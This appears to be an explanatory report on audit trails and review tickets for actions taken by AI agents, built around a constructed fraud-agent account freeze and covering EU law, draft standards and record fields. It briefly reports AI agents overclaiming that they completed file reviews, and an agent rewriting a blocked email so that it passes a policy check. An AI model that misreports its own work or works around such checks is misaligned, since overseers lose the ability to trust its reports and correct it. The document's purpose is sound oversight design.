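# Audit trails and automatic human-review tickets for actions taken by AI systems

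## What is recorded and reviewed when an AI system acts on its own

An audit trail for an AI system is a chronological record of its actions, detailed enough for someone who was not there to work out what happened. Such records matter more now that AI systems freeze customer accounts, block messages, change server settings and send email, often with nobody watching. An organisation can pair the record with a review ticket. When the system acts, software opens a task in a work queue, and a person must then assess the action.

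An *automated action* is a change that an AI system makes in the world, or in another computer system, without a person approving that particular change first. An automated action that stops or restricts something, such as a freeze or a block, is also an *intervention*. An *audit record* is the stored entry that describes one automated action, or the set of linked entries if several systems each hold part of the information. An *audit trail* is the ordered collection of these records for one system. A *review ticket* is a request for a named person or role to examine one automated action, or a batch of them, by a deadline.

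An action counts as approved only if a person approved that particular change, not just that kind of change. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three permission settings for each kind of action: always allow, needs approval, and block. A user who picks "always allow" for sending calendar invitations has not approved any particular invitation, so every invitation the system later sends is an automated action. Batch approvals are less clear-cut. In a worked example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), one approval can cover several documents emailed to one recipient, with each document identified by a digital fingerprint. The person has approved each document, though all at once, so it seems right to count those emails as approved.

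### Agents, tool calls, harnesses and gateways

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). An *agent* is a model together with the software that lets it act in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until the task is finished or it needs a person.

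To do anything beyond writing text, the model produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as "freeze account" and an account number. The request has no effect until the *harness*, the software that runs the agent, passes it to the right function. The harness then returns the result to the model, and it usually writes the agent's log as well. Simpler systems also take automated actions. A fraud model has no loop and makes no plan, but it can decline a card payment in a few milliseconds without human approval.

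A *gateway* is a component outside the agent that every action of a given kind must pass through. In Zhao's teaching case, which is invented, a firm's document agent emails an attachment to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The mail gateway, which carries all the firm's external email, logs the delivery, but the approval server has no approval for it. Someone who had only the agent's own log, which records the click, could easily have thought the email was approved.

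Some gateways decide whether a tool call may run, as well as recording it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe Aegis, a program they built that intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the delay is a poor reason to omit such a checkpoint. The program counts as a gateway only if the agent cannot bypass it. A block made without consulting a person is itself an automated action.

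### Freeze F-1042, a constructed example

A hypothetical payments firm runs an AI fraud agent that watches transactions around the clock and is allowed to freeze a customer's account when it finds signs of theft. In one month it freezes 10,000 accounts, or about one every four minutes.

Freeze F-1042 is one example. At 02:14 on a Tuesday, the agent examines an account that has just sent three transfers to a new payee from a phone new to the firm. The model produces a tool call for a freeze, which the harness passes to a gateway in front of the firm's account system. The gateway checks that the firm's rules let the agent freeze an account on these grounds, gives the action the identifier F-1042 and forwards the call to the account system, which applies the freeze. An audit record enters the trail under that identifier, and the same event causes the ticketing software to open a review ticket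 for the fraud team, due by noon. At 09:40 an analyst opens the ticket, reads the record and calls the customer, who explains that he had bought a new phone and was paying a builder. The analyst concludes that the agent followed the rule but was wrong about the customer. He lifts the freeze and enters his verdict, which joins the audit record, and the ticket closes.

The value F-1042 is a *correlation identifier* that appears in every entry about the action, across all systems that record it. Without it, the analyst would have to match the gateway's entry to the account system's entry by time and account number, and could choose the wrong entry if another freeze also matched.

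An account freeze is awkward to supervise because a person can undo only part of it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sorts the actions of financial agents into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. Drafting a memo for a person is fully reversible, releasing a wire transfer is irreversible, and placing a hold or blocking a card is "partially reversible". An analyst can unfreeze a customer's account, but cannot undo the delay if the freeze stopped her from paying her builder that morning.

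### Three arrangements of human involvement

The firm in the hypothetical example could have put its analyst at a different point in the process, or left him out. The three possible arrangements differ in when a person looks at an individual action.

**A person approves the action before the agent takes it.** F-1042 would have waited in a queue until an analyst approved it, and if the transfers had been theft, the thief would have had the rest of the night to continue. Hsu and colleagues place this arrangement at T2 on an autonomy scale from T0 to T4. Their example is a loan-origination agent that pauses before each write to a system. They count a deployment as T2 only if the approval log shows that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If people accept everything by reflex, the deployment belongs at T3, whatever its settings.

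**A person reviews after the action.** The agent acts at once, and someone checks the result by a deadline, as in F-1042. Review tickets exist mainly for this arrangement. It suits actions that cannot wait and that a person can at least partly undo, but the customer bears any mistake until the reviewer gets to it.

**A person checks what the agent did only after a complaint, an alarm or a loss,** and there may be no record to check. Many systems that seem to have review after the action may belong in this category. At T4, the top of the scale, Hsu and colleagues describe systems such as those that make real-time card-fraud decisions. These act within fixed limits without approval at the time and notify a person afterwards. A notification is weaker than a ticket because nobody has to answer it.

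Other papers use labels that do not match these exactly. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a person as "in the loop" when they approve every consequential action, "on the loop" when they watch alerts or a dashboard and step in on exceptions, and "out of the loop" when they give only occasional guidance. None of these arrangements requires a person to examine each action afterward. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists a "post-execution review", but the agent shows its results before it commits them or continues, which is closer to a late approval. The same survey describes escalation, where the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, halts it and brings in a person. Escalation lets a firm mix the arrangements. For example, the fraud agent in the constructed example might freeze ordinary accounts by itself but ask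 before freezing an account that a hospital uses to pay its staff.

Estimates of how common each arrangement is vary by data source. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* found human approval in 36% of the agent loops in a public collection, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live production systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated from nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, while 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and the company could see little of the systems its customers had built around the model.

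In coding, at least, agents increasingly act without a person's approval. The same study found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check, rather than user approval, the default on most of its subscription plans, having found that users approved 97% of the prompts anyway. An automated check does not involve a person, so each change of this kind adds to the number of actions that people can examine only afterwards, from whatever record exists.

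### Debugging logs and the AI's own account

Nearly all software already writes logs, but a debugging log is meant to help an engineer find out why a program failed or ran slowly. For the constructed freeze F-1042, a line recording that a freeze call succeeded in 212 milliseconds would be enough for that purpose. A reviewer could not learn from that line which account the agent froze, on what evidence or under which rule, so an audit trail needs to record these details too. Nian and colleagues describe a similar log that contains a database call but neither the query nor the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. They add that existing tools often miss or barely represent retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents.

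The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". An *audit trail* must also let someone reconstruct and examine the sequence of activities around an operation, from its inception to its result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit trail that is also tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to an entry can be detected, and that links technical events to the approvals and waivers people gave. Ojewale and colleagues argue that the tools developers use to track their models serve developers' needs and often omit who approved a change and why. The paper covers a model's life from training to deployment rather than an agent's individual actions, but the same criticism applies to records of those actions. Deleting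 an old audit trail to save disk space, as an engineer might reasonably do with a debugging log, destroys evidence.

An agent's own summary of its work cannot serve as the record of its actions, although it is easy to read and takes almost no effort to produce. Two studies of coding agents from September 2026 support this. One of them, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), compared agents' closing messages with the tool calls that the harness had logged, across 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 calls. A message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that tried to rebuild the log from the message alone recovered roughly a fifth of it. Leaving things out is partly the purpose of a summary, since developers don't want to read a list of sixty file reads.

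An agent's account of its work can also be misleading, which is a worse problem than brevity. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once, and used the tool calls to establish which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report misleadingly claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, although the researchers had applied no pressure to conceal anything. A freeze is probably harder to misdescribe than a long review of files, and neither study looked at fraud agents. Still, the constructed firm has no good reason to use the agent's explanation of F-1042 in place of entries the agent did not write. The explanation can go into the audit record, labelled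 as the model's own statement.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose the customer in the constructed example complains that she lost the builder because of the freeze. Nian and colleagues start with a similar failure, in which an agent emails information it should have kept private, and list three questions this leaves open: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

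For F-1042, the entries for the transfers, the tool call and the freeze are enough to establish what happened. To tell whether the freeze was allowed, the firm also needs the text of the rule in force at 02:14, which did allow it. Responsibility is harder to assign because the agent asked for the freeze, but a manager had accepted a new phone and a new payee as sufficient grounds, and somebody else had decided that the agent could act on them at night without approval. Nian and colleagues observe that in real deployments responsibility often forms a chain from the user through the agent and its tools to an outside service, possibly with a human approval along the way.

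*Accountability*, *auditability* and *auditing* have different meanings here. Accountability is the aim that an auditor can tell whether the system followed policy and, if it broke a rule, who or what must answer for the breach. A system has auditability when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" in much the same sense, as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

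Nian and colleagues' central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They do not claim that auditability is enough. If the hypothetical firm kept a flawless trail of 10,000 freezes but nobody ever opened it, the freezes could be audited but would not be, and the woman with the new phone would still be locked out of her account. A review ticket makes someone carry out a small audit while the mistake can still be fixed, but it cannot supply evidence missing from the trail. If neither the record of F-1042 nor any other record had shown which version of the rule applied, the analyst could not have determined whether the freeze was allowed. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable and treat it as a third possible audit result, alongside compliance and violation.

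## Deciding which actions need a record and a review

An organisation that wants an audit trail needs a list of the actions its AI system can take without approval. The system's permissions are a better source for this list than its past behaviour, since an agent may hold a permission for months before using it. At the hypothetical payments firm, an engineer goes through every function the gateway accepts from the fraud agent. Besides the account freeze she expected, she finds that the agent can lift a freeze, close an account, ask a customer to confirm a payment, write a note on a customer's file, and change the threshold above which it treats a transfer as suspicious.

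For each action on the list, the firm has to decide whether to record it and whether a person should review it. The law settles only some of these decisions.

### Record-keeping and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its logging duties to "high-risk" systems. This legal category covers AI in certain regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and AI intended for particular purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some police work (Annex III). According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

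- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may lead to a substantial modification of it;
- helping the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

Article 12 does not generally list which actions to record or require a record of each one, although a provider could hardly serve these purposes without recording nearly every action. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. Because the logs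 only have to include inputs that led to a match, they may hold no record of a person whom the system wrongly failed to recognise.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. It does not require a review ticket for every action. The Act comes closest to requiring approval of individual actions in its rule on biometric identification, under which two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

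Articles 19 and 26, quoted in the record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025), require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

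Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and set 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. The regulation does not change the wording of the four articles. For AI in some regulated products, however, the Commission may limit duties under Articles 12, 14 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

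If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union applies the same rule to further units of the same type and model, so a company could buy a copy of an older system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 12. Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

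The hypothetical fraud agent is probably outside Article 12. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exception applies if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, even if someone later uses the output in a credit assessment. The firm should not rely too heavily on this, because the guidelines are still a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that they will remain non-binding even when final and that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

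The draft also says that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. Nor does splitting an agent into several linked agents, if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The European Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among "essential private services". A fraud agent can therefore cut someone off from an essential service even though Article 12 does not apply to it, so the Act's categories are a poor guide to how much harm a single action can do.

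### Data protection, platform and financial rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more likely to affect the fraud agent. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a firm should check the current text.

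A freeze that stops a customer paying the rent is probably significant enough to fall under Article 22, though it is arguable whether every freeze is. The analyst's review of F-1042 at 09:40 would not take that freeze outside Article 22, because the freeze had already taken effect at 02:14 without any human involvement. So in practice any customer may ask for a person to look at a freeze, and the firm cannot tell in advance who will ask. It needs a record of all 10,000 freezes, and staff must be able to open a ticket for any of them on request.

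Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must normally send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes the user's content, or suspends the user's account or payments, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. In the statement, the service must disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also send these statements to a public database run by the Commission, and they may not rely on automated systems alone to handle the resulting complaints. These duties would apply to an AI system that blocks posts on a social network, but not to F-1042, because a payments firm that freezes an account over suspected theft is not moderating content.

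Financial supervisors have begun to address AI agents directly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, did so in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. The risks it lists include agents that act without human approval and multi-step reasoning that is hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should be in the loop and how to track what agents do. The report adds no new legal requirement and leaves each firm to decide which actions to track and which need human involvement.

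Together, these rules require a lot of recording but rarely a review of each action. When they do require human review, it is usually because someone has complained or asked for it. This leaves most decisions about review tickets to the organisation.

### What the draft logging standards add

Two technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it, and once the EU cites prEN 18229-1 in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

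Neither standard was finished in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached final draft, while the European one was only at enquiry, an earlier stage at which national bodies comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months before their duties begin. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body, DIN, issued it in English in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

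The earlier international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), much of which is public, makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. Developers must consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. They must also explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, so a firm that leaves an action out of its log would have to write down why. That seems a sensible habit whether or not the standard applies. Triggers for logging come from normal operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight such as a manual intervention.

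The European draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. For the hypothetical firm, a freeze that failed to expire after 24 hours would be an event. CEN's definition of harm is much narrower and includes damage to property only when it can lead to injury, ill health or interference with fundamental rights. A customer who only loses a builder over a delayed payment may have suffered no harm under that definition, so the firm would do better to use a wider one of its own.

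### A method for sorting actions

Singapore's guidance is closer to what a firm needs for this task. The Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, but says that continuous oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale".

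IMDA's framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment over a set amount. At the highest, it needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards. These levels describe how a person works with an agent over a whole task. A list of actions needs a finer division, because the same agent may safely write a note by itself and still need permission to close an account.

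One workable method is to take each entry on the list, imagine the worst plausible mistake, and answer four questions about it.

*How fully can someone undo the action?* The answer should include who can undo it, how quickly, and what damage would remain. Lifting a freeze on an account is harder to reverse than imposing one, because a thief can empty the account within seconds and the firm may never recover the money.

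Whether an action needs a record and a review depends partly on how badly it could hurt the person affected. The typical case is a poor guide to this. Most customers can manage for a morning without one bank account, but a customer whose only account receives her wages may miss a rent payment.

*How many people could it affect?* A change to the fraud agent's threshold is one action in the log, but it changes how every customer is treated, so the firm should weigh it by the number of people affected.

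*Does the action change anyone's legal position?* Closing an account ends a contract. Refusing a benefit or suspending a user may trigger the duties described above, regardless of the amount involved.

The most serious of the four answers should decide the treatment, because a weighted average would let a small number of victims offset the fact that nobody can reverse the action. For example, a wire transfer to the wrong person affects only one customer, but nobody can get the money back.

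| Treatment | When it fits | Constructed fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The effect is irreversible or severe, reaches many people or ends a legal relationship, and waiting is safe | Closing an account, lifting a freeze, changing the threshold |
| Review of every action | A mistake could hurt someone seriously, but delay would defeat the purpose and a person can still repair most of the damage | 2,000 high-risk freezes a month |
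| Review of a sample | A mistake is a nuisance that the affected person can quickly end | 8,000 low-risk freezes a month |
| Record only | The action has almost no effect by itself | Writing an internal note, asking a customer to confirm a payment |

Every row includes a record. The difficult cases are actions that are severe enough to need approval but too urgent to wait for it. The firm can often replace such an action with a smaller, reversible one. For example, if the agent flags a customer for suspected money laundering at 02:14, it can freeze the account and leave a person to decide in the morning whether to close it.

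An action can also need stricter oversight because of its context. Freezing a hospital's payroll account, for example, might need approval first. A list with a single entry for "freeze account" would miss this, so the entries should describe kinds of cases as well as functions.

### The 10,000 freezes

In the constructed example, "high-risk" describes the harm to the customer if the freeze is a mistake. The term is unrelated to the AI Act or to how sure the agent is that it has found a thief. The firm counts a freeze as high-risk if it stops all outgoing payments and only a member of staff can lift it, as was the case with F-1042. A low-risk freeze stops only transfers to new payees, leaves the card and regular payments working, and ends as soon as the customer confirms his identity in the app.

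The firm opens a ticket for each of the 2,000 high-risk freezes. From the other 8,000, software picks 400 (5%) at random. The agent must not influence the choice, nor should the team that runs it, since either could make the results look better than they are.

Suppose analysts find that 12 of those 400 freezes were mistakes. The estimated error rate is then 3%, or about 240 wrong freezes in the month, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 140 to 410. If they found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 60 customers, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size.

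Reviewing a sample shows the firm how well the agent is doing, but it does little for customers outside the sample. In this example, the analysts would correct 12 mistakes and never see the other 228 or so. The firm can defend that only because those customers can lift the freeze themselves. If the app's identity check stopped working, or if many elderly customers did not use the app, the same freezes would belong in the group that gets a full review.

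Random sampling is also slow to catch a sudden fault. If a bad update made the agent treat every phone of one brand as new, the agent might freeze 500 accounts in an hour. About 25 would enter the sample, and they might wait in the queue until the next day. The firm should therefore set a threshold for freezes per hour under any one rule, and have software open one urgent ticket for the whole batch when the count passes it. A customer's complaint should also open a ticket, whether or not the freeze was in the sample.

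These choices give the fraud team 2,400 routine tickets a month instead of 10,000, plus the complaints and the batches. The firm needs to revisit the split as results come in. If most of the 12 mistakes involved customers travelling abroad, the firm could review every freeze involving such customers for a while and keep sampling the rest.

### How much to record, and for how long

The strongest reason to record every automated action is that nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter. The ISO/IEC document acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that relevance shifts as users and conditions change. A firm can decide later to review more actions, but it cannot record those it skipped. If the firm deliberately leaves some freezes out of the trail, an auditor who finds a freeze without a record also has to work out whether policy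 or a fault explains the gap. And if someone has put an action in the wrong row of the table, a record gives others a chance to find the error.

The objections to keeping full records are mainly about privacy, cost and volume. A full record of F-1042 could contain the customer's transfers, the name of his builder and details of his phone. Collecting 10,000 such records a month would create a target for thieves and data that curious employees could misuse. The GDPR allows a firm to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. ISO/IEC's draft warns that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow the AI system down. An analyst who must search thousands of routine entries for one important line may also miss it. The Digital Services Act makes some allowance for volume by exempting deceptive bulk advertising, or spam, from the duty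 to send a statement of reasons.

These objections apply much more strongly to recording every detail than to recording every action. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 records take up 200 megabytes, which costs next to nothing to store. Costs and privacy risks grow when the firm also keeps every document the agent read and every intermediate step it took. A reasonable policy is to keep a short record of every action but be selective about the supporting material. The firm could store the full evidence for high-risk freezes and, for other freezes, only what an analyst would need to answer a complaint. An ordinary debugging log, kept for a short time, is usually enough for internal steps that change nothing.

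The same distinction helps decide how long to keep logs. The AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months, which can easily be too short. Suppose an account freeze in January causes a customer to miss a loan payment, and she finds out about the missed payment in September, when a bank turns her down for a mortgage. A firm that deleted its logs after six months could not tell her why it froze the account. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft European standard would have providers keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

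The GDPR's limits rule out keeping everything indefinitely. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft standards by a German engineering association, reports that the international draft reserves long-term storage for logs that regulation or other law requires. The hypothetical firm could sensibly keep the short record of each freeze until the customer can no longer bring a claim over it, and delete the bulkier evidence sooner unless there is an open ticket, complaint or lawsuit. How long it keeps the short record depends on national law and the financial rules that apply to the firm, so its lawyers should set that period. The software should carry out and record each deletion.

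## What the record of one action should contain

An audit record should contain enough information for someone who was not there to decide whether the action was allowed, whether it was a mistake, and how to reverse it. The table shows an invented example, the record of freeze F-1042 after the analyst has closed the ticket. The record is short because it refers to the bulky evidence instead of copying it.

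| Fields | Question they answer | Constructed entry for F-1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | Which entries describe this action? | F-1042 |
| Identity | What acted, in which version, and for whom? | Fraud agent 3; model 7.2; configuration 118; acting for the fraud team, no individual user |
| Authority | What allowed it? | Permission to freeze accounts; freeze rule, version 4; gateway decision: allow |
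| Trigger and inputs | What set it off? | Transfers T-901, T-902 and T-903; payee P-448, first paid at 01:58; phone D-206, first seen at 01:51 |
| Action and arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | Freeze account A-7731; scope: all outgoing payments; ends when staff lift it |
| State of the account | What changed? | Before: open, no restrictions. After: frozen |
| Outcome | Did it work? | Applied; one attempt, no errors |
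| Times | When did it happen? | 10 November 2026, UTC: requested 02:14:07.310, in effect 02:14:07.522 |
| Undo | How can someone reverse it? | Staff return the account to its earlier state; the customer must resend refused payments |
| Review | Who checks it, and what did they find? | Ticket R-2210, fraud team, due 12:00; closed 09:58: rule followed, freeze mistaken, lifted |

Several systems write parts of this record, and the correlation identifier joins the parts.

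### What each group of fields adds

The identity fields name the agent and the versions of its model and configuration (its instructions, tools and thresholds). A change to any of these can change which accounts the agent freezes. If complaints double in a week, an engineer can sort the freezes by configuration number and see whether the rise began with configuration 118. Zhao would also record the versions of the tool definitions and of controls such as an approval gate. Without them, an auditor cannot check a firm's claim that it runs the agent it documented.

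The record should also name the person or system for whom the agent acted. The fraud agent in the constructed example acts for a team, while an email assistant usually acts for one employee. When agents hand work to each other, the record should show the whole chain of handoffs. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log holds only the second agent's request, an auditor cannot see where the task came from or that the second agent chose the add-on during the run.

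The fraud agent's authority consists of a permission to freeze accounts and a rule that sets out when it may do so. The record needs the rule's version, because firms revise their rules, and the gateway's decision, as evidence that something checked the request.

The trigger and inputs are hard to record because the facts behind a decision can change afterward. Phone D-206 was new to the constructed firm at 02:14, but by Wednesday the firm's list of devices will show it as the customer's usual phone. If the record only linked to that list, the freeze would look baseless. The record should either copy the few values that mattered, as the table does with "first seen at 01:51", or link to a saved copy of the data that won't be updated.

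*Arguments* are the inputs to a tool call that determine its effect. "Freeze account" describes all 10,000 of the constructed firm's freezes, which differ only in account, scope and end date. For an email, the most important arguments are the recipient and the attachment. In Zhao's invented teaching case, the log entry for a properly approved email contains the recipient's address and a fingerprint of the attached file, so an auditor can match both to the approval and to the mail gateway's delivery log. For a change to the fraud agent's threshold, the record should include the new number. If the agent leaves out an argument, the receiving system may fill in a default, so the record should show both what the agent sent and the value that took effect.

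The record should contain the state before and after the action, because the request alone doesn't show what changed. For example, a request to freeze an account that is already frozen may succeed and change nothing.

The outcome field should allow "unknown" as well as "success" and "failure". If the harness waits five seconds for the account system and then gives up, the freeze may still have gone through. The outcome should stay "unknown" until something checks the account.

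The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and tries again, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether it was routine or a way around the policy. If a log shows no retries, there may have been none, or the software may not have recorded them. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, though they regard the problem as open. An entry such as "one attempt" partly solves this problem.

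A single timestamp would not show the delay between the request and its effect. In F-1042 the delay was 212 milliseconds, but if the account system had been busy, the delay could have been ten minutes, long enough for a thief to send another transfer. Times from different systems are comparable only if their clocks agree. If the account system's clock were 300 milliseconds behind, F-1042 would seem to take effect before the agent requested it.

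The undo entry is useful mainly because it saves an analyst with a customer on the phone from having to search a manual. It should also list any effects that reversing the action won't fix, such as payments the bank refused overnight. The ticket number links the record to the review, and the verdict is added to the record when the ticket closes.

### Three missing fields

In the constructed example, version 3 of the rule allowed a freeze only if the suspicious transfers came to more than €5,000. The firm dropped that condition when it adopted version 4 on Monday evening. The three transfers came to €4,200, so only version 4 allowed the freeze. If the record of F-1042 had no rule version, the analyst would need a dated history of the rule to decide whether the freeze was allowed. Even with that history, he would not know which version the gateway had checked, because a server that missed Monday's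 update might have been applying version 3 all night.

If the record omitted the scope, he could not tell whether the freeze had stopped every outgoing payment or only transfers to new payees, so he could not judge whether the customer's rent was at risk. The firm also could not tell whether F-1042 was one of the 2,000 high-risk freezes, which each need a ticket, or one of the 8,000 low-risk ones.

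The analyst needs the account's earlier state to know what to restore when he lifts the freeze. Another team might have restricted the account on Monday because of a court order, and setting the account to "open" would remove that restriction as well.

### Proposition 1: one missing field, many undecidable rules

A gap in the format that every record follows does far more damage than a gap in a single record, as in these examples. Nian and colleagues set this out as Proposition 1 of their paper. It applies to structural rules, which software can check from recorded fields, such as "the agent may stop all outgoing payments only if the phone is new".

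An auditor can decide whether a run complied with a rule only if the log preserves every field needed to decide that rule. Those fields may be spread across the records of several steps in the run, such as the tool call, the gateway's check and any approval. If any needed field is missing from all of these records, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated".

The proof only applies that definition, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. The result matters because R depends on which fields the log keeps, not on how many entries it holds. Suppose the constructed firm's format had no field for scope. At ten entries per freeze, the firm would collect 100,000 entries a month and still could not decide the rule about new phones for any of its 10,000 freezes. Any other rule that mentions scope would also be undecidable, such as a ban on full freezes of hospital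 payroll accounts or a requirement to open a ticket for every full freeze. More logging would help only if some of the new entries contained the scope. An investigator could not recover the scope later if every entry omitted it and the surviving content held no trace of it.

The missing field can be in another system's entry. If the account system records the scope, and its entry and the agent's both carry the identifier F-1042, then the scope is in R and the rule is decidable. This works only if the link between the entries survives. In another part of Zhao's teaching case, the agent's entry for an email has no correlation identifier or reference to an approval, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Somebody may well have approved the email, so Zhao concludes that the case is undecidable, that reporting a violation would be an error, and that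 the lost log is a separate record-keeping failure.

The proposition is stricter than some cases require. For example, a rule might allow a freeze only if both the phone and the payee are new. If the record shows that the customer had paid this payee for years, the freeze broke the rule, whether or not the phone was new. So a firm that never recorded phones could still find some violations, although the whole rule is undecidable under Nian and colleagues' definition. But the firm could not show that any freeze complied, which would be uncomfortable if a regulator asked questions, so it has a selfish reason to keep good records.

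Some rules cannot be checked from a log's fields, however many it has. Nian and colleagues mention the rule that an agent "should not disclose information that could identify the customer". Somebody has to read the message to judge whether it breaks that rule.

The proposition is most useful before the firm has built anything. An engineer can write down each rule, list the fields needed to decide it, and compare that list with the planned format. Nian and colleagues' measure for this is the share of rules that are decidable from the record. If 17 of the constructed firm's 20 rules are decidable, the share is 85%, and the engineer can use the other three to identify which fields to add.

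### Published field lists

Three of the published lists that a firm might start from are Internet-Drafts. These are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft expires after six months at most and can be changed or withdrawn at any time. None of the three creates a legal duty.

The best established of them is by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The July version sets out seven minimum entries for an audit event:

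- the agent's authenticated identifier;
- the user or system that delegated authority to it, if there is one;
- the tool or resource;
- the action requested and the decision to authorise it or not;
- the time and a correlation identifier;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause.

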